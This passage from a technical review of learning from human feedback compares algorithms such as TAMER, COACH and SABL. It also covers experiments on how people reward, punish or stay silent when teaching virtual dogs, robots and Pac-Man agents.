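With a learning rate of 0.9, the dog forgets almost everything except the latest feedback, so it changes its mind after a single punishment, while the two action-signalling dogs need four. The 2021 version gives a similar explanation, that an action-signalling learner is hard to change once it has formed a strong belief. It also states that the learning rate of a Q-learner doesn't affect teaching, which is why the researchers varied only γ. But it does, because with a learning rate of 0.1 the same myopic dog would need three punishments instead of one.

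A learner that changes its mind quickly is especially useful in this task, because the teacher has to teach something false first. The dog starts beside the door. If the teacher truthfully rewards it for going right, it goes through the door, returns to the same tile and goes right again. It then reaches the other tiles only by chance, when it takes a random step to the left, about once in 20 steps. The quickest method is to lure the dog to the far end by rewarding left or punishing right, as gently as possible, and then to reverse the lesson on each tile. This method succeeds every time and takes 11 steps on average, whichever learner is being taught. People needed 21 to 25 steps when they succeeded.

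The low success rates for action signalling are therefore weak evidence against the idea that people use rewards as messages about what is right, because in this garden honest messages fail with any of these learners. The results do show that the action-signalling learner is a poor choice when a teacher needs to change the lesson halfway through.

The 2021 version reports the same experiment with different numbers. It reports 305 participants and success rates of 56% for γ = 0, 28% for γ = 0.9 and 35% for action signalling. The group sizes that fit these percentages are exactly those of the 2020 groups with the preview, excluding the dogs that averaged their feedback, so these are almost certainly the same people. The 2021 rates are probably higher because the 2020 version excluded dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, attributing their quick learning to luck or a misunderstanding.

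Chuang and colleagues also tested whether people adapted their teaching. They took each person's feedback for each step on each tile, shuffled it into a random order, and used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs. No dog learned the task from any participant's shuffled feedback. The order mattered, as it must when the teacher first has to lure the dog away from the door. This shows that people changed their feedback as the lesson went on, but not that they worked out which kind of learner they had and adapted their teaching to it.

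### What a message can do that a treat cannot

Even if a running total of treats works as well as Bayes' rule, a teacher's intentions matter to an engineer when the learner has to go beyond the steps the teacher has judged. *Social is special* (Ho et al., 2017) describes what a learner gains by treating feedback as information.

Praise is "reward feedback" when the learner treats it as something to collect, and "value feedback" when the learner treats it as a statement about how valuable an action is. Value feedback is similar to action signalling, but they differ when, for example, two routes lead to the house and one is slightly longer. A teacher who signals right actions punishes the first step of the longer route because the target policy wouldn't take it, whereas a teacher who reports values gives that step a fairly high score. Many teachers probably do a bit of both, and the nine-tile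 garden was too simple to distinguish them.

The 2017 paper describes three kinds of inference that value feedback makes possible:

- **When the feedback stops.** A learner that collects praise has no reason to go on once the praise ends, and gradually unlearns the behaviour. For a learner that reads praise as information, the end of the praise is not bad news about the action. (Some algorithms also draw conclusions from a teacher's silence, which a later section covers.)
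- **From one step to a whole plan.** A mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and then a shiny butcher's knife. If the child understands why she objects, he also learns not to climb onto the counter or play with the knife, although she has never scolded him for either.
- **From the chosen action to the alternatives.** If a teacher rewards only the best action, a reward for one action also means that none of the others is better. A treat that is only a treat has no such implication.

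A learner that keeps a separate total for each step cannot make any of these inferences. To make them, it needs a prior that connects one step to another, such as the assumption that the teacher has a goal and that good steps lead towards it. Such a prior helps only if it matches what the teacher wants. The narrower prior in Experiment 3 was a modest attempt to connect steps, and it slowed learning because the learner at first treated the path tiles as possibly rewarding in themselves.

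Most of the 2017 paper is an argument about how people *should* teach and learn, supported by evidence from other fields. For example, it describes a study in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had not been rewarded. That is hard to explain if the children were eating it only for the rewards, though they may have grown used to the taste.

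The paper also uses the argument to explain why field researchers have found few clear cases of animals using rewards and punishments to train their young or enforce cooperation. Biologists expected many species to do this, since almost all animals can learn from rewards and punishments. Ho and colleagues suggest that feedback is an inefficient way to teach unless the learner can work out what the teacher means, which humans do unusually well. This fits the evidence, but researchers may also have found few cases because such teaching is hard to observe in the wild.

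Ho and colleagues (2019) concede that the contrast between treats and messages has limits. If rewards were arbitrary signals, a teacher could just as well use a shock to mean "correct" and a biscuit to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would do this. People seem to rely on the pleasantness of a treat to make its meaning clear, so the same biscuit can be both an incentive and a message.

### Punishment that costs nothing

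One way to separate a message from an incentive is to remove the incentive. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) asked people about punishments that clearly express disapproval but do no harm. People expected these to work as well as harmful punishments. This evidence avoids the problem with positive cycles, because a reward learner, even a myopic one, has no reason to change its behaviour after a punishment that does it no harm.

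An earlier conference abstract, *Punishment*, describes four experiments on the same idea. In some situations, people preferred costless punishments to ones that impose a cost. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected a person to learn more from it when the message was easier to infer.

These results concern what people *expect* to work. They don't show that harmless punishments actually change behaviour as much as harmful ones. People may also see a harmless punishment as a warning that a harmful one will follow, which would make it an incentive. In addition, the person being punished can be expected to understand a hint, whereas a teacher may expect less of a dog or a program. The garden experiments reduce this last concern because people gave similar feedback to a virtual dog and a virtual child, but they knew that both were characters in an online task. Most of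 the evidence that people use rewards and punishments as messages comes from overlapping groups of researchers around Ho and Cushman. Ho and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether parents create positive cycles that real children exploit.

If punishment is a message, its meaning should depend on who sends it. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes a model in which people decide whether to punish partly by predicting what observers will conclude about their motives. In *What people learn from punishment*, participants read about authorities in unfamiliar societies who punished someone, and judged both how wrong the act was and what had motivated the authority. MIT's *Learning from punishment* reports that in such experiments, people's earlier beliefs about the authority and the act affected how far they changed their minds. Someone who already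 thinks an authority is biased may take a punishment mainly as further evidence of that bias.

An action-signalling learner assumes that every teacher is sincere and knows what is right, and it leaves out what the teacher believes about the learner. Ho and colleagues discuss experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. When people thought that the teacher did not know how able they were, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought that the teacher did know, this reversed, presumably because a teacher who praises an easy success doesn't expect much more. The action-signalling model cannot reproduce this reversal, since it assumes that feedback depends only on whether the action was right.

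## Does the same action earn the same feedback as the learner improves?

TAMER and the action-signalling learner are both based on the assumption that a given step earns the same feedback however the learner usually behaves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls this a policy-independent model, because it ties the feedback to a fixed, ideal policy. When feedback is policy-dependent, its sign or size for the same action changes with the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues found signs of this in the dog experiment mentioned in the first section. They proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage, and built COACH on that idea. The evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour is fairly good, but the advantage explains only part of it.

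### The same step by three dogs

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour that started with a step to the left, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

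Each participant then trained one dog for three rounds, giving feedback after every step on a slider from −50 to +50. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the alright route. The first step of the third round was therefore identical in all three groups, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for it.

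| Dog's behaviour in rounds 1 and 2 | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so now improving | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright, so unchanged | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good, so now getting worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

Feedback to the improving dog differed significantly from feedback to the unchanged dog and to the worsening dog (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). Feedback to the unchanged and worsening dogs did not differ significantly.

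MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but the means, spreads and test results together suggest roughly 15 to 20 per group, which is small. In a two-sided test, the praise for the improving dog would not have been significant at the usual 5% level (p would be about 0.09). It is therefore fairly certain that people were kinder to the improving dog, but less certain that they praised it on average. The gap between the mean and median feedback for this dog suggests that most people praised the step while a minority punished it quite hard.

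Contrast could also explain the result, since people who have just watched two bad performances may find any third one better. They might then have praised the detour even if the bad performances had come from a different dog. The experiment can't rule this out, and the labels may have added to the effect by shaping what people expected. For an engineer, though, the two explanations have much the same consequence, because in both cases a step's feedback depends on what came before it.

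### Three strategies from animal training

Changing the feedback as the learner improves is also standard advice in behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology concerned with training animals and people. MacGlashan and colleagues pick out three strategies:

- **Diminishing returns.** The trainer gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. That saves effort, and there is no need to announce when training is over.
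- **Differential feedback.** The trainer gives more praise for a large improvement than for a small one, which shows the learner what matters most.
- **Policy shaping.** The trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it later, once the learner can do better. The learner then always has a direction to move in, even if it is nowhere near the best behaviour. (An unrelated learning algorithm has the same name.)

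The advantage produces all three. Suppose a learner has three actions in some situation, with action values of 1, 2 and 3, and that its later behaviour stays the same. The value of the situation is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Subtracting it from the action values gives the advantages:

| What the learner usually does | Value of the situation | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
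|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Always the middle one | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Half middle, half best | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always the best | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Under diminishing returns, praise for the best action shrinks from +2 to 0 as the learner adopts it. Under differential feedback, a learner that always takes the worst action gets +1 for a modest improvement and +2 for a large one. Under policy shaping, the middle action earns +1 when the learner is poor but −1 when it is excellent.

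Diminishing returns would also explain why rewards shrank over time in Ho and colleagues' garden task, which the action-signalling model couldn't explain. But teachers getting tired would produce the same decline. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which feedback should change from praise to punishment, which fatigue wouldn't cause.

### Where the advantage doesn't fit

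The dog experiment only partly matches the table. A dog that had always taken the detour took it again, so the advantage of its first step was about zero, but people gave that step −18.3, the harshest average of the three groups. If feedback followed the advantage, the good dog would have received the harshest feedback, because it had fallen furthest below its usual standard.

A plausible reason for the harshness is that participants had already seen the detour twice. Many had presumably punished it both times, and the scripted dog had not responded. A good dog that takes a detour once may seem to have just made a mistake.

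People's written comments on learning robots also suggest that feedback depends on how the learner behaved before. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two learning robots, a cleaning robot and an arm that pushes a box of medication across a table. After each clip, participants wrote how they would help the robot to learn better. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the 204 answers and concluded that teachers consider, among other things, whether a fault is a persistent pattern or a single event. Teachers also judged a robot sometimes against its own past or expected behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and sometimes against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). The participants never gave a reward, so their answers can't show how much each standard affects a number on a slider. But a mixture of the two would explain why people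 punished an unchanged detour and were kinder to the same detour when it was progress.

Trainers also give more praise than they would if their feedback were the advantage. Averaged over the actions a learner takes, the advantage is always zero. In the third row of the table, for example, half of the actions earn −0.5 and the other half +0.5. A trainer who gave the advantage after every step would therefore give equal amounts of praise and punishment in the long run. In the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment. Some may have responded mainly to the good steps, but even then their feedback was not the advantage.

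The advantage also depends on what the learner will do next. A dog that always goes up from the start tile and then turns straight back never reaches the house, so going up is worth nothing and its advantage is zero. Most people would surely still praise the dog for setting off in the right direction. Participants in Ho and colleagues' first experiment praised correct steps, although a different dog took each one and they couldn't know where it would go next.

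### How COACH learns

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second component that estimates how good each situation is. After every step, the critic calculates

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s),

which is positive if the step went better than expected. On average, δ equals the advantage of the step. If people already supply something like the advantage, the algorithm doesn't need a critic, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) accordingly describes COACH as substituting a person's feedback for δ.

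The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and learning means changing θ so that the expected return ρ rises. A standard theorem gives the direction of the change:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) × Σ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over all states and the second over all actions. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that most increases whatever follows it, π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and d(s) is how often it visits s, with later visits counting for less. COACH turns this formula into a rule for single steps:

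1. The learner can't add up every state and action, so it uses the ones it meets while acting.
2. It meets its favourite actions more often than the others, so it divides by π(s, a) to stop them from counting too much.
3. It doesn't know Q(s, a), so it uses the trainer's feedback f instead.

The result is

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a dog goes up from the start tile only 20% of the time, and the trainer praises it with +0.5 when it does. With α = 1 and the simple policy that MacGlashan and colleagues used in their simulations, the probability of going up rises to about 36%. If the dog already goes up 95% of the time, the same praise raises the figure only to 95.2%. Feedback of zero changes nothing, so the dog keeps what it has learned when the trainer stops.

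The algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback meets one condition. On average, it must equal

Q(s, a) − v(s),

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in that situation. Subtracting it does no harm because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. Whatever makes one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total, so an equal bonus or penalty for every action cancels out on average. Setting v(s) to the value of the situation gives the advantage, but setting it to zero or to the value of perfect behaviour works too.

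This freedom solves several of the problems above. A generous trainer who adds 0.5 to every response still meets the condition, and so does a strict one who compares each step with the best possible one. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice estimates it from past behaviour. If the learner changes quickly, the trainer may still be comparing its actions with its old behaviour. That only shifts v(s), which makes learning noisier without changing its direction.

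The dog experiment therefore tested something COACH doesn't depend on. The researchers varied the dog's history but kept the step the same, so they measured how the baseline v(s) moves. The proof of convergence requires feedback to match the differences between actions, so that at any given moment, a step worth one point more than another earns one point more. To test that, an experimenter would have to give people dogs with the same history and vary the step. The result is thus a stronger argument against algorithms that are sensitive to a moving baseline than for COACH in particular.

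### How less praise can unlearn a behaviour

TAMER is sensitive to such changes in feedback because it stores a prediction of the trainer's feedback for each action and compares the predictions. If a trainer gives the middle action +1 early on, and the best action only +0.5 later when the learner has improved, TAMER ranks the middle action higher. It has to try the middle action again and be punished for it before it gets the order right.

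MacGlashan and colleagues saw a related failure on their TurtleBot. They trained the robot to do five things, of which the last two combine simpler lessons:

| Behaviour | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Approach a distant ball and back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one | Learned | Learned |
| Follow the ball | Learned | Learned |
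| Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Go to the cylinder, after following the ball there | Learned | Failed |

TAMER failed at going to the cylinder because its credit window was too short. It failed at going back and forth because, after the trainer taught it how to behave around the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. In all five tasks, the trainer had to repeat some earlier feedback.

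To isolate the cause, the researchers designed a lesson in which the robot should stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving several rewards in quick succession, which the program added into one large signal, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot then drove forward.

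Suppose, for illustration, that the burst led TAMER to predict feedback of 5 for staying, and the later lesson led it to predict 3 for driving forward. A single reward of +1 for staying is then lower than predicted. If TAMER corrects its prediction by 60% of the error, its prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6. This is below 3, so TAMER drives forward. With COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

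So gradually weakening praise can harm TAMER, but stopping it doesn't necessarily, because the 2009 version ignores silence. The harm also depends on the interface. If a trainer has a single reward key and presses it once each time, every reward is +1, so the trainer can praise less often but not less strongly.

The robot study shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen with ordinary trainers. The researcher who trained the robot deliberately reduced the praise over time and matched it to how much the robot improved, as COACH's design assumes, and the team chose the staying lesson to provoke the problem. They also built the robot's visual features by hand from the colours of the ball and the cylinder. Later versions of COACH store the policy in a deep neural network, which can learn from raw images. GUIDE, a more recent method, went back to one-step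 rewards.

### When the algorithm expects a different kind of feedback

A designer rarely knows in advance whether a trainer will score single steps, say which actions are right or praise improvement. So researchers have simulated each kind of trainer with each kind of learner to find out how much a mismatch harms learning.

MacGlashan and colleagues used an eight-by-five grid. The goal was worth +5, and each square on the direct route to it was worth −1. One simulated trainer gave only these rewards. Another also gave +1 for every correct step. A third calculated the exact advantage of each step under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran every combination 99 times and compared how many steps the learners needed to reach the goal.

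With the bare task rewards, Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail. COACH did poorly because this version had no eligibility trace to carry credit back to earlier steps. When the researchers added one, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. With praise for each correct step, Q-learning got stuck in loops that earned positive reward, while TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. Q-learning mostly struggled, and in 14% of runs it still did badly after 100 attempts. The typical TAMER run caught up with COACH after about ten attempts, but 29% of TAMER runs never improved.

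Unlike the robot's version of TAMER, the one in this simulation added each piece of feedback to a running total, so a small reward could never lower an action's value. The 29% of failures must therefore have a different cause from the robot's unlearning. One possible cause is the moving baseline, because an action that was an improvement early on can build up a large total that later punishment takes a long time to cancel out.

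*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, by Shah, Halpern and colleagues, repeated the comparison in 2021 with a modified COACH. They had noticed that the original leaves out the discount factor, so it behaves as if γ were 1. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, so the learner should go right. The original COACH may go left because it counts the later 10 in full. The modified version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. Its eligibility trace doesn't fade during an attempt, so every signal also counts towards all the earlier steps.

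Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback. With one-step rewards, the trace adds up all the rewards that follow a step, as the theorem about ∇ρ requires. With labels (1 for a right action, 0 for a wrong one), the learner gets the highest total by choosing the right action every time. With the advantage, the feedback for later steps averages zero, so crediting it to earlier steps makes no difference in the long run.

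Their simulation used a ten-by-ten grid and ten runs per learner, each with 150 attempts. The table combines it with the 2017 results:

| Learner | One-step reward | Label: right or wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH without a trace (2017) | Poor | Good | Best of the three learners |
| E-COACH (2021) | Good | Good | Good |
| TAMER | Poor in 2021, could fail in 2017 | Good in both | Had difficulty in 2021, 29% of runs failed in 2017 |
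| Q-learning | Good in both | Good in 2021, caught in loops in 2017 | Good in 2021, 14% of runs failed in 2017 |

The two studies disagree about Q-learning with labels. Shah and colleagues argue that it must learn the target policy, because a learner that is always right earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mistake removes a term. This infinite sum assumes that the task continues after the goal, and the argument is sound in that case. If the rewards end at the goal, a positive cycle can earn more than reaching it. The argument therefore doesn't explain why Q-learning also did well in the 2021 simulation, which consisted of separate attempts. A low discount factor could explain it, but the paper doesn't report the value used.

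The same doubt applies to E-COACH, whose proof for labels relies on the same endless sum, and to a lesser degree to the advantage. Suppose a trainer gives the advantage plus a bonus of 0.5 for every step, which would be closer to how people behave. Without a trace, the bonus cancels out. But with a trace that doesn't fade, each step also gets credit for every later bonus, so steps that prolong the attempt look better than steps that finish it. A long trace would thus bring back the problem of positive cycles. The TurtleBot's trace for ordinary signals faded too quickly for this to have much effect.

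In theory, E-COACH is the safest of these learners because its designer doesn't have to guess which kind of feedback trainers will give. But both comparisons used only simulated trainers, which were perfectly consistent and responded to every step without delay. Judging by the human experiments, real trainers would probably mix labels with praise for improvement, and neither study tested a mixture.

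### Can teachers tell that a learner is improving?

A teacher has to notice improvement to praise it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked the 34 people who watched the cleaning robot and the robot arm to estimate, after each clip, how much of the task the robot had learned. The clips came from the early, middle and late parts of training. The average estimates rose steadily for both robots and tracked their real progress. Observers also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and that the arm overtook it later.

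The participants' written comments were less accurate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went through the 816 statements about how the robots learned and found three recurring misreadings:

- Observers took exploration for aimlessness. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all".
- They overlooked gradual gains, or dismissed a success as an accident. Another wrote that the robot's knowledge "vanishes" when it made a mistake on its third attempt.
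- They thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared more about avoiding furniture than about cleaning.

The averages and the comments are compatible because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across 34 people. But each robot has only one teacher at a time, so individual errors matter. A teacher who overlooks gradual gains compares a good step with the robot's old behavior and praises it too much. COACH can handle this error as long as it affects all actions equally. A teacher who decides that the robot isn't learning may do more harm, for example by telling it to try a different approach just as the old one is about to work.

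Such mistakes are easy to make with Q-learning because its progress can stay invisible for many attempts and then appear suddenly, as Sophie's players noticed.

Hilpert and colleagues propose showing teachers this hidden progress as an "Aha!" expression. Their signal, Insight, is the average absolute value of δ over the last few steps. In simulations of a cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight grid, it peaked at the rewards early in training. Later the peak moved back towards the robot's first steps, and the signal faded as the behaviour settled. Nobody has yet tested whether teachers understand it or give better feedback with it. Insight shows how much the robot's estimates are changing, whether δ is positive or negative, so breaking a vase can raise it just as cleaning the floor can. A teacher who wants to praise improvement would still have to judge from the robot's behaviour whether the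 change was for the better.

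## What does it mean when the teacher says nothing, and how much do teachers differ?

A teacher who sees a learner improve often stops responding, and many algorithms record this silence as a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), point out that it is unclear how a learner should respond to a zero. It could keep the action, because 0 is better than −1, or try another one, because that might have earned +1. Zeros also reduce the effect of earlier praise. If an algorithm averages the feedback for each action, and a correct action earns +1 once and then nothing the next nine times, its average falls to 0.1.

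TAMER's 2009 version ignores silence, which keeps silence from weakening the effect of praise but discards anything the teacher meant by not responding. Silence means disapproval when a dog trainer who rewards with treats withholds one after a mistake, but it means approval from a trainer who only scolds. Other teachers are silent because they have looked away or are tired of pressing keys, so their silence is unrelated to what the learner did.

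### Four training strategies

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had volunteers train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat came from one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the learner did not need to plan ahead. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

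In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) sorted these sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and to more than half of its wrong ones. They also gave the task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues used much the same categories for a longer task, in which 30 workers taught a dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room".

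| Strategy | Right action | Wrong action | Volunteers, rats (227 sessions) | Workers, rats (519 sessions) | Workers, rooms (307 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 41% | 86% | 2% |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 55% | 11% | 4% |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 1% | 2% | 81% |

The volunteers and the workers had the same task but different backgrounds and incentives. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training groups, one of them devoted to training with rewards. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The workers earned a bonus if the dog got at least 90% of the task right, so they had a reason to give it as much information as possible. Loftin and colleagues also left out workers' sessions in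 which the dog learned less than half of the task, which may have removed some of the trainers who stayed silent more often.

The rooms task changed how people gave feedback far more. The dog took many steps in a row and most were right, so Peng and colleagues think people saw little need to comment. The label "inactive" is a bit harsh, since these trainers still gave rewards and punishments, though not for most steps. Ho and colleagues' two styles in the garden task differ in which steps deserve a reward, while these four strategies differ in when people respond at all.

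The learner's appearance seems to matter less. Workers divided their feedback in much the same way whether they were training a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such details influence trainers, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

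Some people also change strategy as they teach. In the first volunteer study, teachers kept the same strategy in both halves of 122 of the 144 sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant "allowed for mistakes in the beginning" because the dog was new to the task, but punished mistakes later. This participant's silence was therefore a stronger sign that the dog had acted correctly late in training than early on, when mistakes also met with silence.

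### Inferring the lesson and the strategy together

The 2014 report also introduced Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm that uses the trainer's strategy to interpret silence. It assumes that the trainer judges each action as right or wrong, with a small probability of error ε, and then decides whether to respond. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems right and with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

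(1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻ if the action was right, and

ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻ if it was wrong.

For a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the model predicts these responses:

| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Punishment | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Silence | 14% | 86% |

Suppose a rat appears at a new point and the dog considers all four directions equally likely to be right. The dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. If the dog knows the trainer is reward-focused, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "left" from 25% to about 5%. With a punishment-focused trainer (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), silence raises it to about 67%. With a balanced trainer, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the probability stays at 25%.

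SABL needs to know the strategy in advance. Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, works it out during training:

1. It starts with a guess about which action is right in each situation.
2. It checks how well each possible pair of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the trainer's responses if that guess were correct.
3. It gives every action a new score, α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences, and picks the action with the highest score in each situation. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems to be reward-focused and positive if the trainer seems to be punishment-focused.
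4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its choices stop changing.

If I-SABL were certain that it had the reward-focused trainer from the table, it would count each silence as about 0.6 of a punishment. It can work out what kind of trainer it has only after rewards and punishments have shown it the right action in some situations, because it has to see whether silence tends to follow right or wrong actions.

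### How much does this save?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that stored average rewards. One was modelled on TAMER and ignored silence, and the other on Cobot and counted silence as zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the other two in 17% and 19%. SABL's advantage can't come from interpreting silence better, because Loftin and colleagues had configured it for a balanced trainer, which made it ignore silence too.

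A more likely reason is that the learners handled mistakes differently. SABL counted only the last signal for each action, while the other two added up every key press. If a trainer pressed the reward key three times by mistake, the other two needed three single punishments on later occasions to bring the average back to zero, but SABL needed only one.

The second volunteer study is a better test, because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two learned half or three quarters of the task about equally fast, and I-SABL pulled ahead only towards the end, as expected, since it first has to work out the trainer's strategy. But only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and most of them had dog-training experience. Reward-focused trainers, whose silence carries information that SABL ignores, were therefore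 common.

Both studies measured how many actions the dog needed, not how many signals the trainer gave. Loftin and colleagues measured the savings in feedback with simulated trainers, who taught an agent to reach one of 48 possible goals in a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding certain obstacles:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting a balanced trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 steps, 39 signals | 47 steps, 41 signals |
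| Reward-focused | 69 steps, 54 signals | 153 steps, 71 signals |
| Punishment-focused | 76 steps, 15 signals | 191 steps, 37 signals |

I-SABL cut the number of feedback signals by about 60% with a punishment-focused trainer and by about 24% with a reward-focused one. In the reward-focused case, the margins of error for the signal counts overlap, but the saving in steps is clear. The savings differ because a reward-focused trainer gives more and more rewards as the learner improves, whereas a punishment-focused trainer falls silent, and I-SABL treats that silence as approval. Punishment-focused trainers, with whom I-SABL saved the most signals, were rare in the rat task. The simulated trainers also followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumes and never changed strategy.

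Assuming the wrong strategy for a trainer is worse than ignoring the trainer's silence. When SABL was set up for a punishment-focused trainer but was taught by a reward-focused one, or the reverse, it failed to learn the task in most runs.

### Advise, and 26 teachers of Pac-Man

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), had already treated feedback as evidence about the right action. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the teacher: the probability C that a piece of feedback is correct. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given situation, the probability that the action is right is

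C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If feedback is correct 80% of the time and there are two more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Silence does not change Δ, the difference between approvals and disapprovals.

Advise then combines this evidence with what the agent has learned from the task's own rewards. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose Q-learning would choose the approved action 30% of the time and the only alternative, which has no feedback, 70% of the time. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 and 0.7 × 0.5, so the approved action's share rises to about 45%.

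A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting approvals and disapprovals "essentially" turns them into values, although Griffith and colleagues had said that their method, Advise, avoids this. The objection is fair, since Δ is a running total much like the one in the action-signalling learner. But Advise never sums this total over future steps, so positive cycles don't harm it.

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise with a simulated teacher. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), tried it with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same actions. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with the help of each person's feedback, and the researchers averaged its score over all of them:

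| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher. They accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher accepted only one way to win and marked every other move as bad, including winning ones.

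In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. The agent learned faster when the algorithm counted silence as approval than when it counted silence as disapproval, even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

We can't yet conclude that people mean silence as approval. The researchers had recorded the videos while playing the game themselves, so most of the actions were sensible. When they replaced the human feedback with a file that approved of every action, the agent did better than with one that disapproved of every action. Counting silence as "good" would therefore have helped regardless of what the teachers meant by it. A designer can't assume the same rule will work for a learner that begins by acting at random, because most of the actions that pass in silence may be bad.

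Telling people that silence means "good" lowered the scores, perhaps because the instruction asked them to save their approvals for the very best moves. An algorithm that ignores silence then misses much of their praise.

### Why teachers go quiet

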